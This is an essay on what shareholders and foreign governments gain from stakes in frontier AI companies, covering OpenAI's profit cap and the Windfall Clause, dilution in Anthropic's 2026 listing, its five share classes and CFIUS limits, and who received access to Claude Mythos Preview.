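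This cap helps shareholders because payments to Microsoft come out of revenue, before any profit is divided. A saving of $97 billion would leave the owner of 1% of OpenAI up to $970 million better off before tax. The arrangement also shows that shares aren't the only way to make money from an AI company. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total. Much of that is presumably OpenAI's bill for computing power, which OpenAI has to pay whether or not it makes a profit.

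### The case for caps and the Windfall Clause

Altman once said that if OpenAI built AGI it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be okay for one group to have all of that. That seems right, because people who had no say in whether to build AGI would bear many of its risks, and investors don't need unlimited returns to invest. A cap fixed in advance gives the public a claim on extreme profits before anyone knows which company will earn them, when giving them up is still fairly easy.

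In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a version that any company could adopt. A company would bind itself to give away a significant part of its profits if they became extremely large, for instance more than 1% of the world's output. OpenAI's cap limited each investor's return to a multiple of their investment, whereas the Windfall Clause would apply to the company's profit as a fraction of the world economy, regardless of when an investor bought in or at what price.

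Suppose the promise covers 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. Nvidia's profit in its 2025 financial year was about $73 billion, one-sixteenth of that threshold, so it would have owed nothing. A company with a profit of $3.2 trillion would give away $400 billion, and its shareholders would keep $2.8 trillion. This limit is much looser than OpenAI's, which gave the nonprofit every dollar above the caps.

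O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law would let directors sign a windfall clause, and that a company might do so for the goodwill, since the promise costs almost nothing unless the company becomes extremely rich. But no major AI company seems to have signed one. OpenAI's profit cap came closest in practice, and OpenAI adopted it before the proposal came out.

The main argument against caps is that they discourage investment. In the earlier example, the cap removed three-fifths of the stake's expected value, and an investor who expects less will either pay less or invest in an uncapped competitor. Caps most discourage the investors who take AGI most seriously, because they expect the most from the outcomes that a cap removes. OpenAI has had trouble raising money even without a cap. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and EconoTimes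 reports that it later cut both figures because investor interest fell short. A country might accept lower investment in its own companies, but if only the most public-spirited company adopts a cap, investors could move their money to the others.

Durability is a bigger problem, in my view the decisive one for anyone counting on the money.

OpenAI's cap lasted six and a half years, and OpenAI removed it before there were any profits above it to hand over. The pressure was all towards removal, because investors and employees stood to gain a fortune, while the people who would have benefited from the excess were mostly unaware that they had a claim. Outsiders also couldn't easily enforce the original terms. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found that he had sued too late (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files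 confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A Windfall Clause might be harder to escape if it named beneficiaries who could sue, though a company earning several per cent of world output would be very hard to beat in court.

### What a cap leaves alone

A profit cap changes who gets the money, but not who can run the best model or what they can use it for. If a country had put $10 million into OpenAI in 2019 and the stake's uncapped return was a thousandfold, the country would collect $1 billion with the 100-fold cap and $10 billion without it. If OpenAI's models later enabled the United States to disable any rival's power grid, the country's own grid would be equally exposed in both cases, unless the other $9 billion could buy a defence.

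Very large fortunes bring political influence, so a profit cap may indirectly limit investors' power by keeping some of those fortunes from forming. But OpenAI's design would have sent profits above the cap to the nonprofit that already controlled the company. If OpenAI had become as profitable as it hoped, one small board would have directed both the most capable AI systems and trillions of dollars.

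Other parts of the 2019 design had more to do with power. OpenAI was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, called for OpenAI to stay bound by its founding purpose of making AGI benefit all of humanity. When OpenAI revised its plans in May 2025, the campaign's strongest objection was that directors of the new corporation would no longer be legally required to put that purpose first. Such a duty can affect what a company builds and whom it supplies before there are any profits to cap.

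Even with a cap, the public in some countries may have no claim on the excess profit. OpenAI's would have gone to an American charity supervised by American state officials. The charity could choose to spend its money in Kenya or South Korea, but neither government could have demanded any of it. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) about the restructuring, OpenAI pointed to the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that it brought to California. A US government stake in OpenAI, which some people have proposed, would favour Americans still more directly.

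## Dilution and unpaid dividends

Without a profit cap, a shareholder's part of the profit depends on the fraction of the company they own, which usually falls over time. AI companies pay for much of their computing power by selling new shares. Each sale reduces earlier owners' percentage of the company unless they buy enough of the new shares.

### How a stake shrinks

Suppose that after a round of fundraising the new investors own a fraction d of the enlarged company. An existing owner who bought nothing keeps (1 − d) of their old percentage. Over several rounds,

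final stake = initial stake × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) × …

A country that starts with 1% and sits out five rounds at 8% each ends up with 1% × 0.92⁵, or about 0.66%. If the company starts out worth $100 billion and its value doubles with each round, the stake still becomes far more valuable:

| Round | Company's value | Country's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
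| 1 | $200 billion | 0.92% | $1.8 billion |
| 2 | $400 billion | 0.85% | $3.4 billion |
| 3 | $800 billion | 0.78% | $6.2 billion |
| 4 | $1,600 billion | 0.72% | $11.5 billion |
| 5 | $3,200 billion | 0.66% | $21.1 billion |

The country owns a third less of the company than it did at first, but its stake is worth 21 times as much. To break even, it only needed the company's value to rise by 52% over the five rounds.

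Dilution at a fair price doesn't cost the owner anything when it happens. If a company worth $92 billion sells new shares for $8 billion, it is then worth $100 billion, because it has the cash. An owner who had 1% of $92 billion now has 0.92% of $100 billion, and both are $920 million. Owners lose money if the company wastes the $8 billion, or if it issues the shares for less than they are worth. (A tax payable in new stock, which some people have proposed in the United States, would be an extreme case, since the company would get nothing for the shares.)

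The percentage itself matters for votes, because growth in the company's value doesn't increase a holder's 0.66% of the votes. It also matters when owners are dividing a fixed total. If a government took over the company and set compensation at $1 trillion regardless of its market value, the country would get $6.6 billion instead of $10 billion. Strategic power can also be a fixed total. If the owners were dividing influence over a single decisive AI system, a higher share price wouldn't make up for having a third less of that influence.

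### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic has completed the share sale it applied for in October. It sold the shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on 19 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering closed the next day and raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

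The IPO price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This figure is "fully diluted", meaning it counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The new shares are roughly 8% of that total, the same as a round in the table.

Earlier rounds diluted shareholders slightly less. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, according to the financial news site Caproasia, and $65 billion at $965 billion in May 2026. Both valuations include the new money, so the new investors got about 7% each time. Someone who owned 1% before the September round and bought nothing more would have kept about 0.80% after these two rounds and the November sale, and the stake's value would have grown from $1.7 billion to about $12 billion. The real percentage would be lower because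 Anthropic also issued shares in other ways. For example, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion.

Some of the dilution came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon put $8.0 billion into such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If a company's value rises sharply after it has agreed the terms of conversion, the lender gets shares worth far more than the loan.

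Anthropic made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, attributes $94.3 billion of it to the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. No cash left the company through this part of the loss. It is roughly the amount by which the claims of the instruments' holders grew at the expense of existing shareholders. Amazon's notes became shares when Anthropic listed, and together with its other investments they gave Amazon 14.6% of the company.

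Any new shares Anthropic grants its staff also dilute everyone else's stake, although the company gets work in return. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Those sales may have lowered the price, but they didn't dilute anyone, because the shares already existed.

### Bills that come before shareholders

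Anthropic must pay its purchase and lease obligations before anything is left for shareholders. These obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which describes the amended prospectus of 10 November. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, and about $452 billion of it is due before the end of 2030.

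The total is less exact than it looks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), which covers the previous amendment, mentions $213.8 billion in cancellable or conditional arrangements. Another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments is not in the total. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computers.

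Whether shareholders should worry about this depends on growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. If it keeps growing at close to that pace, the commitments will soon look small relative to revenue. But if revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, less than the $70.7 billion it owes under these commitments in the 12 months to September 2027. It would have to cover the difference and all its other costs from savings, loans or new shares.

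Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering and would have about $250 billion with the new money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a case study for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. So Anthropic probably won't have to sell shares in a hurry. But Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power than it has ordered, and it may well choose to sell shares to pay for the extra.

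The profit left for shareholders can also easily disappear while the business grows. In the third quarter, revenue rose by almost half from the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

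### What a share is worth without dividends

Anthropic pays no dividend and expects to pay none "in the foreseeable future", as Vonk quotes from the prospectus. Its owners can get money only by selling their shares, so it matters what the next buyer is paying for. In the standard account,

price today = (dividend next year + price next year) ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the yearly return that investors demand. Next year's buyer will use the same formula, and so will the buyer after that. Substituting each price into the one before pushes the resale further and further into the future, until all that remains is the sum of the later payouts, each discounted for the wait. Payouts here include share buybacks and money from a takeover. If everyone knew that no owner would ever get a payout of any kind, the only reason to buy the share would be the hope of finding someone more optimistic.

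Delayed dividends keep their present value if the company reinvests the money at the return investors demand. For example, $100 reinvested at 10% a year becomes $418 after 15 years, which is worth $100 today to an investor who demands 10%. But suppose there is also a 3% chance each year that the investor's claim becomes worthless, because the company fails, the host state cancels the claim or AI causes a catastrophe. The claim then has a 63% chance of lasting 15 years, and the $100 is worth only $63 today. For a frontier AI company, the wait could include the years in which AI becomes transformative.

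The current price already depends on very large future payouts. If investors want 10% a year from a $1.5 trillion company that pays no dividends for a decade, the company has to be worth $3.9 trillion by the end. A 4% dividend on that would be about $156 billion a year, more than twice Nvidia's profit in its 2025 financial year.

Since nobody knows whether such payouts will come, the resale price moves with investors' opinions. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.91, 23% below the peak. A commentator quoted by CBS News wasn't surprised, given the "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be.

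A company can't pay out a gain in strategic power, because it can't divide that power among its shareholders. The gain raises the share price only if somebody is likely to pay for it. A government or a rival company might, for instance, pay extra to take control of a company with strategic technology. This possibility is of little use to Anthropic's public shareholders, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote.

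Reinvestment makes a foreign state's position as a shareholder even more awkward. The company spends the money it could have paid in dividends on more computing power and better models. The host state can use those models as soon as they are ready, while the foreign state may have to wait into the 2030s for cash.

### Owning the wrong company

An investor might also pick the wrong company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over improving AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If one company closes the loop well ahead of the others, shares in the others could become nearly worthless just when a country that bought them as insurance needs the money.

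Governments could make this more likely. In one version of Bostrom's proposal, cooperating governments support a single leading company with subsidies and with rules that hold back its competitors, such as limits on their access to advanced chips. The leading company could also buy its rivals. Their shareholders would then be selling a business that the state had deliberately weakened, perhaps to the only interested buyer.

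One remedy is to own shares in all the contenders. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win a prize worth $6 trillion and the losers will be worth nothing, so each company sells for $2 trillion. A country with $20 billion could buy 1% of one company and have a one-in-three chance of $60 billion. Or it could buy a third of a per cent of each and get $20 billion whichever company won. The average payout is the same, but a country that wants insurance should prefer the second plan.

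Some of this spreading happens automatically, because the companies own parts of each other. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, has also bought Anthropic shares. Google builds its own frontier models and holds 13.4% of Anthropic, so a shareholder in its parent Alphabet owns a little of both, along with a huge advertising business. Anthropic has also committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud service, according to Rijo. An investor who doubts that AI companies will have much profit left could do better by owning their suppliers.

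Spreading money across several AI companies only protects against backing the wrong one. If several companies reach AGI at about the same time, competition could hurt all their shares, as Bostrom's paper implies. Some contenders are also hard to invest in. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so most investors can only own it indirectly.

A state project would have no shares to buy, and the host state could start one without seizing a company. It could hire the best researchers, take priority for new chips, license a copy of the latest model, and then do the decisive work in a government laboratory. Investors would still own their shares, and the companies would still sell products such as office software. Owning shares in every AI company in the world wouldn't protect investors, because the decisive work would happen outside those companies.

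Decisive work can also move to an affiliate, a separate company with partly different owners. If the parent owns 30% of the affiliate, someone who owns 1% of the parent has an indirect claim on 0.3% of the affiliate. Directors could agree to such a venture for good reasons, such as sharing its cost with a government, though they can't lawfully hand the company's business to themselves for nothing. Delaware law also lets a company give up its claim to specified kinds of business opportunities in advance. An outside shareholder might not learn which company was doing the important research until long after the decision to move it.

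### Protections and who gets them

Large investors in private companies often negotiate a right to buy into new rounds, which lets them keep their percentage of the company if they can pay. Shareholders in Delaware companies have no such right unless the company's charter or a contract grants it. British law grants one by default, although shareholders often vote to waive it. In American start-ups, these rights usually belong only to investors above a certain size, exclude shares issued to staff, and end when the company goes public.

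They are also expensive to use. To stay at 1% of Anthropic, an owner would have had to buy 1% of each new issue, at a cost of $130 million in September 2025, $650 million in May 2026 and nearly $1.2 billion in November. The total for the three rounds is about $2 billion, more than the $1.7 billion the stake was worth at the start.

"Anti-dilution" terms sound as if they would solve this, but they normally apply only when a company sells new shares for less than an earlier investor paid. Say an investor holds 100 preferred shares bought at $10, which convert into ordinary shares one for one. The company has 900 shares in total and sells 100 new ones at $5. Under the harshest version, a "full ratchet", the investor's price falls to $5 as well, and the 100 shares convert into 200. The more common version uses a weighted average:

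new price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number actually sold. Here the conversion price becomes $10 × 950 ÷ 1,000, or $9.50, so the investor's 100 shares convert into about 105.

These terms help investors in a struggling company, but do nothing for someone whose percentage falls while the share price rises, as is likely at a company that is succeeding in building transformative AI. They also tend to disappear at listing, when preferred shares usually become ordinary ones.

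Small and foreign buyers rarely get these protections because they rarely negotiate. A member of the public accepts the terms in the prospectus or doesn't buy. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale, by contrast, were large technology companies, most of which already supplied it with chips or computing power. AMD had agreed beforehand to buy up to $5 billion of stock as it delivered chips, and half of that purchase is still to come. Few governments can offer Anthropic anything it needs as badly as chips and computing power.

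The offering set aside up to 80 million shares for retail investors in nine European countries. According to Vonk, European and Swiss retail investors together received 9.7 million, less than 1% of the shares in the public offering, and the company didn't say in its notice whether the number was low because of demand or allocation.

Listing makes it easier for shareholders to offset dilution. Anyone who can legally buy the shares can now buy more on the stock exchange, without a special right or the company's permission. But they pay the market price, and if Anthropic sells shares to a favoured partner for less, they can't insist on the same deal.

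## Votes, boards and control

Almost anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, but shareholders have very little influence over what the company does. This matters most to a government that would accept low dividends and heavy dilution in return for a say in what the company builds and whom it supplies.

### From shareholders to models

Four kinds of control matter in a frontier AI company, and different people can hold each one. The first two, economic ownership and votes, come with shares. The third, day-to-day command, is the practical ability to start a training run, change a model's safeguards or cut off a customer, and it belongs to the executives and engineers who have access to the weights and the computers. The fourth, the host state's authority, is the legal power to forbid or require any of this.

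Shareholders' votes influence a company's daily decisions only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the steps between Anthropic's owners and its model, Claude. Owners with the right kind of share elect directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train, price and release the model. An owner who wants a stricter safeguard has to get sympathetic directors elected, and those directors have to persuade the rest of the board and then the management.

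Exercising control through shareholder votes takes time, and listed companies normally hold shareholder elections once a year. Bostrom expects the fastest stages of AI development to resemble a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgment. The outcome would then depend heavily on who already held the key positions.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In most companies, people who own more of the profit also have more votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company where this is hardly true at all. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from two days before trading began, has the same terms:

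| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| F | The seven co-founders' joint company (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
| A | The public and earlier shareholders | Full | One per share, 49.9% in total |
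| N | Mainly business partners | Full | None, unless the law requires one |

The Class T share belongs to a trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and an investor can't buy a place among them. They can elect and remove four of the seven directors, but have no vote on general matters and no authority over daily management. According to Zinner, the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is one of the four current trustees.

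The trust may also learn things that shareholders don't. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

The Class F share gives the co-founders a majority of the general vote, which elects the other three directors and settles most questions that go to shareholders. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that majority. It also doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own, and Lichtenberg points out that each could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep their say. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than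 three of them in it for 90 days.

Class E gives employees votes on certain protections but no money. These votes may matter more than they seem to, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Class A shares are the ones the public can buy. The filing warns that their holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

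Two of the largest outside investors, Amazon with 14.6% of the stock and Google with 13.4%, hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 6.5% in the same class, according to Vonk. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares, which do carry votes, when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. According to loops, holders of voting preferred stock used to elect one of the seven directors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company then asked shareholders to approve the founders' new powers. The founders' share now controls that seat and two others.

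People who buy shares for the money may not mind having weak votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, newly listed American technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have done slightly worse than comparable shares. This helps explain why investors keep accepting weak votes, and why a government that wants influence can't expect other shareholders to fight for it. It doesn't show that weak votes cause high returns, since founders of promising companies can demand more control.

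### The most that a 5% stake could decide

Consider a foreign government's fund with 5% of Anthropic's economic rights, all in Class A. At the offering price, that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold 34.5% of the stock without votes, which leaves about 65% for Class A. The fund's part of the general vote is therefore

5 ÷ 65 × 49.9% ≈ 3.8%

The fund has 3.8% of the votes. It would have only 2.5% if every share with a claim on profits had a vote, but some other investors' shares have none. The fund still can't decide anything with 3.8%. Even if the buyers of all 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering and every other Class A holder voted with it, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%.

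The fund would have more influence if the founders fell out. The Class F votes would then follow the Class A split, so the fund would in effect have 7.7% of the total and could decide a close vote. But the founders would still have their own Class A shares, about 240 million each, which together are far more than the fund has.

If enough founders left, the Class F share would lapse and Class A holders would elect three directors. With a great deal of help from allies, the fund might get its candidates into all three seats, but they would still be a minority that the trust's four directors could outvote.

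A few of its rights don't depend on winning a general vote. Delaware law gives each class of stock a separate vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular, although 7.7% of Class A is far too little to block one. Shareholders can also sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance their interests against its public purpose and the people it affects. In a listed company, anyone with $2 million of stock can bring such a case. Bostrom counts these suits among the ways foreign governments could influence an AI company. The suits are hard to win, because the law protects directors whose decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wildly unreasonable.

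### How Microsoft got its way without votes

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove them at any time. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Microsoft received a slightly larger economic stake than the foundation, but no power to choose directors.

By November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. On 17 November, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did and had no vote to reverse it.

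But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its models. Within three days it had offered Altman a job leading a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to lose money, because the crisis had cast doubt on a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following year.

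OpenAI's board had complete legal control of the company but couldn't use it, because nearly everyone who knew how to build the models was prepared to leave. This is some reason to doubt that Anthropic's trust would prevail in a similar dispute.

Passive investors have less leverage than Microsoft had. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff and run its models on Microsoft's own computers, whereas a foreign fund with $13 billion in OpenAI and no data centres could only have complained. Anthropic's suppliers have leverage similar to Microsoft's. According to Zinner, their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, although there is no evidence that they have used these rights to put pressure on the company. An investment arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, bought non-voting shares in Anthropic in November, but any influence TSMC gains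 will probably come from Anthropic's need for its chips.

A country could have this kind of leverage through its chip factories, electricity or customers. It could then bargain with an AI company without owning any part of the company.

### What the United States lets foreign investors have

A foreign investor who negotiates for better rights than an ordinary shareholder may need the US government's approval. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business, and the president can block them. Bostrom notes that the government can sometimes block even a significant minority stake, or allow foreign investment on conditions that limit the investor's votes and access to information.

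Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review small stakes in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI company very likely qualifies. The review covers a small stake if it gives the foreign investor any of these:

- access to important technical information that isn't public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone to the board;
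- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares.

Some investors from the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are exempt from this part of the review, but not from the review of deals that bring control.

A foreign fund can therefore usually keep the votes that come with a small holding of Class A shares, though those votes don't decide anything. It risks a review if it asks for anything that might let it learn about or influence the technology. The US government's caution is understandable, since a rival state could use a board seat to find out how the best models work. But an ally that wants to know whether a new model threatens its power grid faces much the same obstacle.

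The rules are stricter for companies that do classified work. If a foreign owner could otherwise control such a company, the government may require a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with security clearances vote the owner's shares. The owner keeps the dividends but little else. As an AI company takes on more secret military work, it has more reason to limit foreign investors' involvement, so their influence will probably shrink just as the technology becomes strategically important.

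### Giving other countries real votes

Some proposals would give foreign governments much more power than Anthropic's shareholders have. In Forethought's note on an international AGI project, the philosopher William MacAskill sketches an "Intelsat for AGI", which countries would own jointly, with votes proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%. The other founding members (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning roughly those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies that did so would get no votes.

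Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own, so everyone else's votes would matter only on decisions they could block. MacAskill requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what goals the AI can have, deploying a model and releasing its weights. If all the equity carried votes, blocking one of these decisions would take just over a third of the equity. The eight smaller founders would have only 15%, but if they all sided with the United States, the group would have 67%, just enough to pass the decision.

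The exclusion of companies creates a problem, because every share a company buys leaves fewer voting shares and so raises the American fraction of the vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

of the votes and could take every major decision alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52%.

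MacAskill's main text includes a better protection, missing from the draft treaty in the appendix. Two-thirds of the founding members would also have to agree to any major decision, so any four of the nine founders could block one. Four of the smaller founders would own about 7.5% of the equity on average, so this rule would be worth far more to a country like Canada than its shares.

A veto is much more useful for blocking actions than for getting them taken. Four founders could stop the project from releasing a model they considered dangerous. But if they wanted the project to release a model for their own hospitals and the United States refused, they could not force the release.

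A government might also ignore a vote that went against it. MacAskill would therefore put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. These measures would give the smaller founders a part in day-to-day command, which they couldn't get from any amount of Class A stock. They would be founders because they already share intelligence with the United States or are essential to making chips, and money alone would not have qualified them. MacAskill is sure that many of the details are wrong, but backing votes with physical control seems right.

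Bostrom's proposed company is closer to an ordinary one. His example has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, all with a claim on profits. Anyone in any country might be able to buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. It might let a single country own as much as 20%.

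How much power a 20% stake brings depends on the class of shares. A company with 900 one-vote shares, 99 ten-vote shares and one 1,000-vote share would have 2,890 votes in total. A country that owned 200 of the one-vote shares would have a fifth of the profits but 7% of the votes. The owner of the 1,000-vote share would have a thousandth of the profits and 35% of the votes.

Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but also suggests that the United States could offer other countries the right to buy 1,000-vote shares in exchange for cooperation, such as restricting their chip exports. Friendly governments would then get votes, while rivals might get only profits. Anthropic's listing has moved the world closer to Bostrom's plan for profits but further from his plan for votes.

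### Whether a weak vote is worth having

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank ways of sharing wealth within a country once AI does most of the work, by how much control people would get over the capital that produces their income. Charity from the rich gives the least control, followed by a universal basic income, a sovereign wealth fund, and shares for every citizen. Adding kill switches, which people could use to shut down some of the machines, gives the most.

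Trammell and Ho rank a sovereign wealth fund above a basic income because the fund lets the state govern companies as a shareholder, wherever they do business or move. The ranking reflects a worry that people who live on payments have no leverage if the payments stop. Workers can strike, but people whose labour nobody needs can't. A kill switch would restore something like the leverage of a strike.

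A foreign state that owns 5% of Anthropic has almost none of that advantage. It may even have less control than a citizen on a basic income, who can vote for the government that taxes and regulates the company. Trammell and Ho suggest that the worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries still support large numbers of elderly and disabled people. But that support is enforced by a legal system that punishes anyone who refuses to contribute, and no comparable system forces one state to keep paying another.

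They also mention letting minority shareholders veto certain changes in company policy. A foreign government might get more from a veto over, say, lending a model to a hostile army than from ten times as many ordinary votes. But the government would be asking for a say in decisions about the technology, which is what CFIUS screens for.

The best argument for weak shareholder votes is Bostrom's point that the alternatives offer less, since foreigners would have no votes in a purely American government project. Bostrom also expects an AGI company to consider what its shareholders want besides money more than most companies do, because its products could affect their lives deeply.

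Small shareholders sometimes achieve a lot by persuasion. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, got three of its candidates elected to the board after winning over the largest asset managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies, according to figures Bostrom cites, so persuading a few people can shift many votes. ExxonMobil had no equivalent of the Class F share. The same campaign at Anthropic could fail even if it persuaded every asset manager, although a large protest vote might embarrass the founders into changing course.

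A large shareholder can also expect an occasional meeting with executives, who may want to sell it more shares later. But American disclosure rules generally stop a listed company from privately telling investors anything important enough to affect the share price, such as an unannounced breakthrough in AI, unless the investors agree to keep it confidential.

The meeting is still a chance to raise concerns before a decision, and some executives will listen. The British or Japanese government could probably get a meeting without owning shares, since it regulates a market the company wants to sell in. Shares would be most useful to small countries that an AI company might otherwise ignore, but few of those could afford a stake large enough to get its attention.

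## Access to the technology

Shares in an AI company don't give a government the right to use the company's models, even if it would be content with access and no influence over how they are built. The company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so it owns the models, and its directors decide who can use them and at what price. Amazon holds about a seventh of Anthropic's stock and still needs a contract to offer Anthropic's models to its cloud customers.

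A company can withdraw online access to its model at any moment, but someone who holds a copy of the weights can keep running the model for as long as the computers last. Newer models soon overtake it, though, and frontier AI companies rarely give anyone else the weights of their best models.

### Who got Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company feared that the model would make large cyberattacks more likely, according to Nolan (2026), so it gave access only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for this programme, Project Glasswing, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

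Early access to Mythos was valuable. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Everyone benefits when a partner fixes widely used software, but a country without the model couldn't use it to look for flaws in the systems of its own ministries and power stations. The United States could also use it to attack. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries while the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

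The eleven launch partners probably got access to Mythos because so much of the world runs on their software. At least five of them had invested in Anthropic, but Singapore's experience suggests that investors were not given priority. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had co-led a $30 billion funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in February. On 5 May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, according to the digital ministry, MDDI (2026). Officials couldn't test the model themselves and had to rely on published evaluations and on partners who had it.

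In June Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of these countries, including Australia, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all had state-backed funds invested in Anthropic but are not on the list, though they could be among the unnamed countries. Friendship with the United States seems to have mattered more than shares in deciding which countries got access.

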